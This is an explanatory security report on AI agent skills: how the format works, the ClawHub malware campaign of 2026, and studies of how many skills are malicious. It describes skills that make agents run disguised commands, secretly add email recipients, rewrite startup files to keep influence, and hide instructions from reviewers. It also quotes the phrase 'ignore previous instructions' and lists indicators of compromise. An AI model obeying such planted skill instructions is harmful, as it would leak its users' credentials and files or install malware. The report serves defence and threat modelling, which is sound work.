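# AI agent skills as an attack surface: threat models, incident response and controls for organisations

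## What an agent skill is and why it is a security matter

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that shows an AI agent how to do a particular task. An agent is an AI model running in software that lets it read files, run commands and use online services for a person. This software is called a harness, and examples include Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. People write skills for tasks such as filling in PDF forms, formatting sales reports or putting a website online. They share them through registries, which are public or private catalogues from which others install them.

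Skills concern security teams because an agent follows a skill's instructions with its user's access, and the skill's author is often a stranger. In December 2025, a researcher showed that a skill could deliver ransomware. Real attacks followed in early 2026.

### What a skill folder contains

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md, a text file. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires it to open with a header giving a name (up to 64 characters) and a description (up to 1,024). The text after the header can take any form. The skill's folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, templates or any other files.

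Here is a complete and harmless skill, adapted from the dice-rolling example in Agent Skills' *Quickstart*:

```
---
name: roll-dice
description: Rolls a die. Use when the user asks for a dice roll.
---

Run this command, putting the number of sides in place of SIDES:

echo $((RANDOM % SIDES + 1))

Give the user the result.
```

The part between the dashed lines helps the agent find the skill, and the agent acts on the rest. Larger skills work the same way but contain more files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill with a SKILL.md, a separate guide to filling in forms, and a Python script that extracts the fields from a form.

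### How a harness loads a skill

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so harnesses load skills in stages. At startup, the harness reads just the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill. It usually places them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The model compares each user request with these descriptions. For example, "Roll a d20" matches the dice skill, so the agent reads the whole SKILL.md and follows it. It opens reference files only if the instructions point to them, and runs scripts when the instructions call for them.

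The author's description therefore determines when a skill is used. According to the Agent Skills guide for harness developers, most harnesses let the model judge whether a skill's description matches the task. A broadly worded description can trigger a skill in conversations where the user never thought of using it.

Scripts raise a different problem because an agent can run one without having read it. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, Claude runs a bundled script and receives only its output, such as "Validation passed". The code stays out of the context window, which saves space. An agent may read the script first, as Claude did in the ransomware demonstration, but the format does not require it to.

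### Where the format came from

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. In *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*, Anthropic said it wanted the same skill to work with Claude and with other companies' AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in his blog note *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified". On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a vendor-neutral body, announced that Anthropic had contributed the format to it.

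The format is small, which helps explain why it has spread. A skill doesn't need to be compiled and doesn't require a vendor's programming interface. A harness has to find the folder, show the model the description, and let it read files and run commands, which most coding agents could already do. The format's official site, Agent Skills, lists 37 products that support it, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI.

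Portability makes skills harder for defenders to control. Many harnesses look for skills in the same shared folder, so a skill installed through one becomes visible to the others. Harnesses also search the project the user is working on, so a skill can arrive inside a downloaded code repository without being installed separately. The developer guide suggests loading such skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted, but the standard does not require this.

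Nobody owns a skill name, so a malicious skill can take the name of a legitimate one, according to ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a catalogue of attack routes. Under the convention in the developer guide, a project's skill overrides a user's own skill of the same name. To find out which skills its agents have, an organisation must check the machine and the projects on it, as well as each product's list.

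### Whose access a skill uses, and what one approval covers

A skill has no account or permissions of its own. The agent acts through the harness, which normally runs as the user, so a script that the agent starts can open whatever the user can open. On a developer's laptop, this may include source code, cloud keys and saved logins. According to Anthropic, a skill in Claude Code has the same network access as any other program on the computer.

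Not every product gives skills this much access. The same folder, uploaded to Anthropic's programming interface (the Claude API), runs in a sealed container with no network access and cannot install further software. On the claude.ai website, network access depends on the settings. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the format's security, adds that Claude Code now offers optional isolation of files and network. The format does not set these limits, so what a skill can reach depends on the deployment.

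Users approve a skill based on the actions it declares in its description and header, but the skill can direct the agent to take any action available to the agent. Li and colleagues describe this as a "consent gap". A malicious author can exploit the actions that are available but undeclared. For example, the dice skill declares one command that produces a random number, but the agent might also be able to read the user's private keys and send them to a web address.

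In their account, the approval also carries over to later sessions and applies equally to trivial and irreversible actions. It is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a fixed version of its contents, so if the skill's author later changes the instructions, the existing approval covers the new text.

This is the permissive end of current practice. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, asks the user to allow or deny an installed skill when the agent invokes it, though the user can set a standing permission. In the dice tutorial, VS Code may ask again before the agent runs the command. These prompts narrow the gap as long as people leave them on and read them.

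The format has an optional header field, "allowed-tools", which the specification marks as experimental. It lists tools that are "pre-approved to run", so it seems to let a skill skip approval prompts rather than limit what the skill can do. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the field when authorising tools, but the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, ignores it.

Deleting a skill may not undo what it did. Many agents read standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and a skill that can write to the disk can change those files. The altered instructions then affect later sessions that don't use the skill. Security teams call this persistence, meaning any change that preserves an attacker's influence after the original cause is removed.

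### The ransomware demonstration of December 2025

Inga Cherny, a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, added one small function to an open-source skill that Anthropic had published for making animated GIFs. The function downloaded a second program from the internet and ran it, though it looked like a finishing step for the image. *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes a test in which that program was the MedusaLocker ransomware, which encrypted the files in a controlled environment. The user had approved the skill once and saw no further prompt or warning. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude had reviewed the code inside the skill but could not see the code that the skill would download later.

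Cherny had reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October. The company replied that skills exist to run code, that Claude warns users before it runs one, and that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills". Cherny accepted that skills have to run code, but objected to how much the first approval covers.

Nobody was harmed, and the attack would need a victim to install the altered copy. Any program from an untrusted source could do the same damage. Cato's warning of a multimillion-dollar incident is based on an industry average for ransomware costs, not on the test. But the test showed that a person or model can carefully read every file in a skill and still miss the harmful part, because it may not be in the folder yet. Anthropic's documentation now similarly warns that a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if something it depends on changes, and advises users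 to treat a skill like software they are installing.

That advice leaves users to work out whom to trust, and the registries give them limited help. The major community registries require no security review before publication, according to Li and colleagues.

### Skills beside packages, extensions and MCP servers

Organisations already have rules for other kinds of third-party add-ons. Software packages are ready-made code that developers download from catalogues such as npm and PyPI and use in their own programs. Browser extensions add functions to a web browser. An MCP server is a program that offers agents a defined set of operations, such as searching a company's tickets. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024.

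| | Usual author | What runs | What a reviewer can inspect | What a conventional malware scanner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software package | A programmer | Code with the user's rights, sometimes from the moment of installation | The published code and its list of dependencies | Program files |
| Browser extension | A programmer, usually publishing through the browser maker's store | Code in the browser, within permissions that the browser enforces | The code and the permissions it requests | Script files |
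| MCP server | A programmer, often at the company whose service it connects | A program on the user's machine or on a remote server | The code if it is local and open; otherwise mainly the operations on offer | The program if it is local; nothing if it is remote |
| Agent skill | Anyone who can write instructions | The agent, following the text, and any scripts | Every file in the folder, but not later downloads or how the agent will act on the text | Any scripts, and a text file |

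The last column shows where existing defences are least suited to skills. A conventional scanner can check a skill's scripts by comparing them with known malicious code or watching for suspicious behaviour. But an instruction in SKILL.md to collect a file and send it somewhere contains no code to check, because the agent composes the command when it reaches that line. To a tool that monitors behaviour, this looks like the harness, which the user installed on purpose, running the kind of commands it runs all day.

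Defences against prompt injection face a related difficulty with skills. Prompt injection is text that an agent is given as material to read but obeys as an instruction, such as a hidden order on a web page it was only meant to summarise. Database developers solved a similar problem long ago by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that a customer's name is never run as a command. Li and colleagues argue that skills have no such separation to enforce, because the agent is supposed to obey the whole file. They also argue that the format gives a skill's text the same authority as the system prompt, but this is less certain. In many harnesses the model receives the body of a skill as the result of reading a file, and the same researchers note that models differ in how they handle harmful instructions from skills.

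Agent skills lack restrictions that applied to an earlier design, ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. Plugins ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and were reviewed before publication. Writing one required programming ability, adoption stayed low, and OpenAI closed the scheme in April 2024. An office worker can write a skill in an afternoon, which is much of the format's appeal but also makes malicious skills easier to publish.

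### Terms from security practice

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get in or do harm. Li and colleagues divide the attack surface of skills into four stages: writing, distributing, installing and running the skill. A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Installing a stranger's skill crosses a trust boundary, as does each download the skill makes later.

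A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it and how, and which defences it relies on. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can publish skills under any identity, change them after people have installed them, and control the web addresses from which the skills fetch material. The attacker cannot tamper with the AI model or force anyone to install a skill, so the attack depends on a user or an agent choosing the skill. The defender can inspect a skill beforehand, restrict what the harness may do, and monitor files and network traffic.

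When defences fail, a response team works from a playbook, a prepared procedure for one type of incident. Teams commonly divide incident response into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, recovery, and a review afterwards.

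## The ClawHub malware campaign of early 2026

The first large attack through a skill registry began in the last week of January 2026 on ClawHub, the official registry for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It was gaining users fast, and its developers had renamed it twice in a short time, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report from the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, argues that the name changes left users unsure which sources were official.

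Anyone could upload a skill to ClawHub if they had an account at least a week old on GitHub, the code-sharing site. According to Antiy CERT, this was the only restriction.

### From the first uploads to Koi's audit

Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January, when an account called aslaep123 published a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Researchers had counted at least 14 by 29 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of which came from a single account, hightower6eu.

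The security company Koi was meanwhile auditing all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. On 1 February, Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 appeared to belong to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The report is written in the voice of "Alex", an OpenClaw agent that helped with the audit, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. Koi sells tools for controlling such add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it listed all 341 skills by name, which let others check its work.

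About a third of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Others were disguised as tools for summarising YouTube videos or updating software, and 29 had names, such as "clawwhub", that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's command-line tool. For organisations, the most worrying group was 17 skills advertised as connecting OpenClaw to Gmail, Google Drive and other Google Workspace services, where companies keep mail and documents.

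### How the false prerequisite worked

Nearly all of these skills relied on the same trick:

1. A user looks for a skill and finds one with a sensible name and thorough documentation. Antiy CERT found manuals of 500 to 700 lines, which it suspects the attackers wrote with AI.
2. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", the attackers have written that the skill will not work without a helper program, often called "openclaw-agent". The requirement is false.
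3. On Windows, a link leads to a ZIP archive on GitHub. The archive has a password, which the instructions supply, and a scanner without the password cannot look inside.
4. On a Mac, a link leads to a text-sharing site. The page there gives a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands. An official-looking address appears in the command, but the working part is encoded. It fetches a script, which downloads the malware and starts it.
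5. The malware collects passwords, keys and files and sends them to the attackers.

Security researchers call this kind of trick ClickFix. An attacker persuades people to copy and run a command to fix a supposed problem. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, made the comparison on 4 February in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Antiy CERT thinks technically skilled people were especially exposed because they are used to installing extra components to make AI tools work, and are less wary inside a developer community than they would be with an email attachment.

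Antivirus software had little to detect in the skills themselves. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, examined a skill called "Yahoo Finance" from the hightower6eu account in a report published on 2 February 2026, which it followed with *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026). No antivirus engine flagged the skill, because its archive contained almost no code. An AI-based analysis did flag it, because its text required users to download and run a program from an untrusted source.

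The programs at the end of the attack chain were easier to detect than the skill, which had passed as clean. Sixteen antivirus engines recognised the Mac malware, and its hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) matches one that Koi published. An organisation with up-to-date antivirus software on its laptops therefore had some chance of stopping the attack at the last step.

Researchers differ on whether the instructions were aimed at people or at agents. According to Antiy CERT, the attackers were deceiving people and did not need OpenClaw to download anything. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes instructions that told the agent to decode and run the command. The same text can work on both, because an agent with access to the command line can follow it as easily as a person can. But neither team documents an agent running the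 command unprompted, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### What the malware took and the traces it left

On Macs the malware was Atomic Stealer, also called AMOS, which criminals can rent through the messaging service Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It is an infostealer, meaning malware that collects passwords, keys, cookies and wallets and sends them to an attacker. It first displays a fake system message asking for the user's password, which gives it wider access. According to Koi, it then takes:

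- passwords from the Mac's keychain and from browsers
- browser cookies, which can let an attacker into a service where the user is already logged in
- data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram sessions and chats
- SSH keys, which open connections to remote servers, and the history of typed commands
- files from the desktop and common folders.

The researchers published less about the Windows program. Koi describes it as an infostealer that can also record keystrokes.

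The attack left several indicators of compromise, which are traces that it reached a machine. On Windows, the clearest is a program called openclaw-agent.exe. On a Mac, responders can look in the temporary folder for a program of about 521 KB with a random name of 16 letters and digits. It has no Apple developer certificate, and its signature contains the identifier "jhzhhfomng". Antiy CERT found that string in several different samples, so it is a more durable clue than the hash of any one file. The pasted command may also remain in the Terminal history.

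Network logs may show a visit to the text-sharing sites Glot or Rentry, followed by an unencrypted download from 91.92.242.30. The malware then sends out a ZIP file of stolen data. This sequence is distinctive, but a visit to either site is weak evidence by itself because programmers use such sites every day.

### Variants, and changes that outlast the skill

Some malicious skills did not need the user to install anything further. Two Polymarket tools contained hundreds of lines of working code and one hidden line that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Koi concluded that the line ran when someone searched for a market, but VirusTotal traced it to a start-up function that runs even if the agent only opens the script's help text. If VirusTotal is right, a response team cannot clear a machine just because nobody used the skill.

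Another skill, rankaj, did fetch the weather, but it also sent the attacker OpenClaw's ".env" file, where users commonly store the keys to paid AI services. The theft was hard to spot in network traffic because the keys were sent with ordinary weather data.

VirusTotal's report of 5 February covered these two techniques and three more. The skill evilweather displayed a weather forecast, then tried to add the attacker's key to the machine's list of authorised login keys. If the machine accepted remote logins, this would let the attacker back in without the agent. Another skill, wake-up, told the agent to recommend it to others and to contact an outside server every four hours for new instructions.

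The third, devinism, was presented as "the first AI religion". Its installer added lines to two of OpenClaw's startup files, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md (which describes the agent's personality), where they would remain after the skill was removed. VirusTotal warns that an attacker could use the same method to add a rule such as "always run commands without asking".

This kind of persistence is difficult to detect with ordinary security tools because the only change is a few lines of text in a file meant to contain instructions. No extra program has to keep running, and the machine need not contact a suspicious server. Removing those lines is a separate step in responding to a compromised skill. VirusTotal recommends locking the files by default, monitoring them for changes and reviewing every edit as if it were code.

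VirusTotal said it was seeing all five techniques in active abuse, but its descriptions of the last three are milder. It called evilweather a proof of concept and wake-up an apparent art project or social experiment, and devinism's author described that skill as benign. The February evidence therefore shows that a public skill could rewrite an agent's standing instructions, but not that thieves used the method. The clearest criminal example of persistence from this period is more conventional. Unit 42 reports that some fake updaters set up a scheduled task that kept the connection to the attackers alive after the user had removed the skill.

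### ClawHub's first countermeasures

By 3 February the project had removed the reported skills by hand. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, also added a reporting feature that automatically hid any skill three users had reported.

On 5 February, after the clean-up, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills from one publisher still online. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, described a later batch in which the attackers had moved the false prerequisite to an outside website, leaving only a link in each skill. The site found 40 of these skills still visible in the project's GitHub repository. Anyone checking whether a malicious skill is gone therefore has to look beyond the registry's search page.

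ClawHub then began checking every skill with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill into an archive, computes the archive's hash and looks for an existing result. If there is none, it uploads the archive for analysis, in which an AI model reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a result changes.

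The announcement called the scheme "not a silver bullet" and warned that a harmful instruction in plain language would not match any virus signature. ESET, which sells antivirus software, added that only a small subset of the engines on VirusTotal could analyse and block such skills. In this first version, the scan ran after a skill had been published.

### What got through between February and June

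Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the associated accounts.

Two of the five, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets, and sent users to a text-sharing site to complete a false prerequisite. The server and infostealer were new, but the wording followed the pattern of more than 300 skills that researchers had described in February. ClawHub's automated audit still passed one of the skills and gave no verdict on the other. A rule against that type of instruction might have stopped them, but blocking known addresses and hashes would not have.

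A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from 91.92.242.30, the server from the original campaign. The server was still active more than three months after researchers had exposed it. The malicious command was in a file that many scanners skip, and VirusTotal returned a clean result. A file that the scanner skipped should count as unchecked.

The remaining two contained no conventional malware. Money-radar gave financial advice and steered users towards products that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched its list of about 60 products from an outside site each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. Letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to launch a token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price.

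Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own, so Unit 42 and Koi share a commercial interest in these findings.

Attackers also used this method outside ClawHub during the same months. *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader* (Wani, 2026) describes a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that the security company Zscaler identified in March. The attackers presented it as a way to connect OpenClaw to the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They hosted it on GitHub, where ClawHub's checks do not apply, and Wani lists 13 similar repositories.

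The installation instructions offered two routes. On Windows, a command silently ran an installer that used a genuine, signed copy of the meeting program GoToMeeting to load a malicious component, so the attack blended in with trusted software. The attack then ran Remcos, a remote-access program that recorded keystrokes, copied the clipboard and stole browser cookies, which can help an attacker get past multi-factor login. The manual route, mainly for Mac and Linux users, installed an infostealer called GhostLoader, which used a fake prompt to ask for the user's password and stole SSH keys, wallets and cloud access tokens.

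Wani advises watching Windows machines for a silent installation started by an unexpected program. Other signs are the GoToMeeting file G2M.exe next to an unfamiliar g2m.dll, and connections to 146.19.24.131 on port 2404. Wani writes that either a person or an agent could have run the instructions, but gives no example of an agent doing so.

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, repeated the report in its *Cyber Brief (May 2026)* (2026). The brief is a digest of public sources, so its entry on DeepSeek-Claw does not independently confirm the report.

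In June 2026 ClawHub moved its main check of skills to before publication. IT Brief UK reports that each new version of a skill now goes through three scanners: OpenClaw's own, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for hidden instructions and similar risks. An AI agent receives the results, and ClawScan, the registry's audit system, weighs them with the skill's origin and the publisher's record. Each skill also has a "Skill Card" recording what it does and where it came from. OpenClaw conceded in its announcement of the change that skill files deserved their reputation for being insecure.

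The registry's rules now address the methods used in February. OpenClaw's *API and trust* prohibits disguised installation commands and bulk publishing of low-effort skills. However, HiddenLayer (2026), another security vendor, noted that anyone with a GitHub account could still publish a skill, that skills carried no cryptographic signature, and that ClawHub had more than 70,000 skills by June.

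### What the counts measure

Reports of the campaign give very different totals, partly because the researchers counted different things.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What the figure covers | Malicious | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit | 341 | 2,857 |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Skills from the hightower6eu account | 314 | More than 3,016 from all accounts |
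| Antiy CERT | 5 February | All packages in ClawHub's upload history, including removed ones | 1,184 | Not given |
| Koi | 16 February | Skills found as scanning continued | 824 | More than 10,700 |

Antiy CERT's figure is the highest because it is cumulative and includes skills that ClawHub had already deleted. The effect is large for the hightower6eu account. VirusTotal had analysed 314 of its skills by 2 February, while Antiy CERT found 677 packages in the history three days later.

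Koi's first figure means that about 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious when it looked. The second gives just under 8%, because the registry had grown faster than the number of malicious skills, which had itself more than doubled. The second percentage is less reliable because Koi presents the 824 as a running total, which may include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

Other sources give smaller and larger counts. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, identified only 49 as likely malicious. Paubox (2026) reported that the researcher Paul McCarty had found 386 malicious skills between 1 and 3 February, the same number Antiy CERT gives for uploads on 31 January alone. Counts taken a few days apart could differ by hundreds, because so many skills appeared at once and then disappeared.

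These totals also don't measure the number of attackers. Two accounts published 90% of the packages that Antiy CERT counted, many of them near-copies with a random suffix in the name. An attacker can produce hundreds of these quickly and with little effort, and ClawHub can delete them just as quickly.

### What is known about victims

None of these figures is a count of victims. Downloads are a closer measure, and Antiy CERT recorded 14,285 for the 60 skills it found still online on 5 February. But the number of downloads can differ from the number of victims, because some users will have ignored the false prerequisite, some may have downloaded several of the skills, and security researchers download malicious skills to study them. The total also leaves out the hundreds of skills ClawHub had already removed. At least one malicious skill seems to have reached a wide audience. iTnews' *Under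 malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password traced a "very popular" skill called "Twitter" to a Mac infostealer.

Little is known about harm to organisations. Koi, Antiy CERT, VirusTotal, Unit 42 and Wani document the skills, malware and servers in detail, but none of them names an organisation that lost data or money. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (February 2026)* (2026) reports the closest thing to a confirmed case. The security company Hudson Rock found a live infection in which an infostealer took a user's OpenClaw configuration files, cryptographic keys and personal information stored for the agent. The brief does not link that infection to a skill, and infostealers reach computers in many other ways.

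The lack of named victims is weak evidence that organisations were unaffected. Someone who buys a stolen cookie or cloud key may use it weeks later, and the affected company would see a login from a valid account, with nothing to connect it to a skill an employee installed on a laptop in January.

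## How common malicious skills are

A threat model should cover how likely an attack is, as well as how it works. Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to 18.5%, and estimates of the share with some kind of security flaw reach 37%. The figures differ mostly because researchers counted different things and took their samples from different places.

### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

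Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most rigorous of these counts in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills in public GitHub repositories. They did not collect from ClawHub, and they left out private skills and the official collections that AI companies curate.

To count as malicious in the study, a skill had to show at least one of six behaviours: stealing credentials, sending out sensitive data, running external code, abusing privileges, manipulating the agent, or hiding functions from the user. Its design also had to suggest deliberate abuse rather than a mistake.

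The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns. They used text-matching rules on the scripts and also used an AI model, GPT-5.2, to check the instructions for attempts to override the user or conceal orders. This left 4,287 candidates, 4.4% of the collection.

Each candidate skill then ran in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds while its network traffic and the files it opened were recorded. The containers held fake passwords and keys so that any theft could be detected. Of the skills tested, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an address that their documentation did not mention.

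Finally, two researchers separately examined all 762 skills and confirmed one as malicious only if both rated it at least "probable". That left 157, or about one skill in 627. Most of the skills they rejected were legitimate tools that handle sensitive material, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences. The registries have since removed or delisted all 157.

### What the malicious skills did

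Liu and colleagues divide most of the 157 malicious skills into two types. They call 110 of them "Data Thieves", which download and run external code, usually to steal credentials. Another 16 are "Agent Hijackers", which override the agent's instructions without downloading code. One email skill contained instructions to add the attacker as a hidden recipient without telling the user. Eight skills used both methods.

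The other 23 fit neither type, and a few of them attacked in ways specific to agents. One redirected the harness's requests to an attacker's server, which could then read every prompt and document sent to the model. Another was a copy of a legitimate 484-line presentation skill with three added lines, which made the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful features in the 157 skills and found 84% of them in SKILL.md, which contains the written instructions, and 8.5% in scripts. An organisation that checks only scripts would miss most of these features. Only 15 skills disguised their code, but 115 did something that a reader could not have inferred from the description.

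A single actor produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each posing as a tool for a different brand, in 15 sectors including finance and healthcare. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. Without this actor, the malicious share would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%, and the two registries would have almost the same rate.

### How complete the count is

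The researchers describe 157 as a lower bound. Their test could miss a skill that waits longer than a minute to act, or one that behaves harmlessly when it detects a test environment. They also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, except for a small sample to check their method.

The researchers checked for missed attacks by reviewing 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be real attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. If the same share of all the unconfirmed candidates were malicious, there would be about 78 more malicious skills, and the overall rate would rise to 0.24%.

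The researchers also found that 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated during the test. If all such skills were malicious, there would be roughly 3,850 more malicious skills and the rate would be about 4%, but that figure is doubtful. The researchers call these skills "dormant malware" in one appendix but say in another that the number of dormant threats is unknown. Ordinary software also contains code that runs only under certain conditions, for example on a company's live servers. The 0.16% is best read as the share of skills that the researchers could prove were malicious.

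### Flawed, vulnerable, flagged and malicious

On 5 February, Snyk (2026), a company that sells security scanning, published an audit of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them (36.8%) and a critical one in 534 (13.4%). Human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 (1.9%).

Snyk found 1,467 flawed skills, and only about one in twenty of those was a confirmed attack, but its headline described them as "1467 Malicious Payloads". Snyk's results show prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, but the headline put it at 36%.

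Four words need separating here:

- A **flawed** skill, in Snyk's audit, has any weakness on a list of eight. One is a password left in the text. Another is fetching web content that a stranger could have written, which 17.7% of ClawHub skills do, often because that is their purpose.
- A **vulnerable** skill has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, although its author may have meant no harm.
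- A **flagged** skill has matched a scanner's rule, and the match may be a false alarm.
- A **malicious** skill is one that somebody built or altered to harm its user.

Two studies of the same registries show the gap between these categories most clearly. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), by a team that included four of the researchers who later identified the 157 malicious skills, examined 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. It reported vulnerabilities in 26.1%, about 160 times the share that the later study confirmed as malicious. The difference reflects what the studies measured rather than changes in the registries over a few weeks. Liu and colleagues point out that the earlier method could not tell malice from a developer's mistake, or show that suspicious code would run.

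A scanner can raise far more alarms than there are malicious skills. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of agent settings at Workloft, which operates a fleet of agents. The tool raised 276 high or critical findings. They read all of them and found seven accurate warnings, 269 false alarms and no malicious skills. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to teach the agent to disregard that phrase.

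### How the choice of sample moves the result

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) reports the highest malicious share. It classed 6,637 of the 35,878 skills submitted to the service, or 18.5%, as malicious. But people often send VirusTotal a file because they already suspect it, and registries such as ClawHub send skills for routine checks. The collection does not match any registry a company would install from, so 18.5% is not the risk of an average installation.

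VirusTotal's definition is also broad enough to include demonstrations. One of the malicious skills only opened the computer's calculator, a common way to prove that an attack works. Another was a template with a placeholder where the harmful command would go.

The collection is more useful for showing what malicious skills look like. According to VirusTotal, 62% of them contained no malicious code and relied on plain-language instructions. Only 90 (1.4%) hid those instructions from human readers. Someone who read the files of the others could have seen the harmful part, though it might have looked routine.

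Snyk, by contrast, reports malicious code in all 76 of its confirmed cases. The difference arises at least partly because Snyk's scanner counts a harmful command written in SKILL.md as malicious code.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious depend as much on timing as on the source. Koi's audit of ClawHub, at the height of the February campaign, found about 12%, and Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% from the same period. Later and broader collections give much lower rates. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*, ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and flagged about 25,000 (2.8%) as suspicious and more than 3,000 (0.3%) as malicious.

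Paubox reports ESET figures showing that malicious skills increased fivefold between March and May, from around 600 to more than 3,000. Over the same months, the number of skills scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

The kinds of attack that researchers find also depend on their sample. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86% of which relied on a false prerequisite. Brand impersonation by one actor dominated the collection of Liu and colleagues, which excluded ClawHub. A company that bases its defences on reports from one registry may prepare only for the methods of a few publishers.

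### From a rate to a likelihood

A rate becomes a likelihood once a company knows how many different third-party skills it has installed. If a share *p* of skills is malicious and the company picks *n* at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a rate of 157 confirmed malicious skills in 98,380, a random set of 200 skills has about a 27% chance of including at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.9984²⁰⁰). At Koi's rate of 341 in 2,857, a random set of ten has a 72% chance.

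| Source of the rate | Malicious share | Chance with 10 skills | Chance with 200 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, without the largest actor | 0.07% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Liu and colleagues, all confirmed cases | 0.16% | 1.6% | 27% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | 0.33% | 3% | 49% |
| Snyk, confirmed cases | 1.9% | 18% | 98% |
| Koi, ClawHub on 1 February | 11.9% | 72% | Nearly 100% |

A company would have an even chance of installing at least one malicious skill after about 434 skills at the rate Liu and colleagues found, but after six at Koi's rate. Which registry staff use, and in which month, can therefore matter far more than whether they install 50 skills or 100.

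These are the chances of installing a malicious skill, not of being harmed by one. Harm often depended on a further step, such as the false prerequisite on ClawHub.

### Why real installations are not random draws

The true chance of installing a malicious skill is lower than the formula suggests because people don't choose skills at random. They favour popular skills and known publishers, and many malicious skills are near-copies that few users ever see. Snyk found malicious code patterns in 5.3% of ClawHub skills but no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. This suggests that popular skills are safer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Snyk had tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used skills.

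Malicious skills also come in batches, such as the 85 from one actor or the 314 that VirusTotal traced to a single ClawHub account. The formula assumes that installations are independent. If staff tend to install several skills from the same publisher, the company is more likely to end up with either several malicious skills or none. For the same average number, this lowers the chance of having at least one, but a company that has any will have more of them on average.

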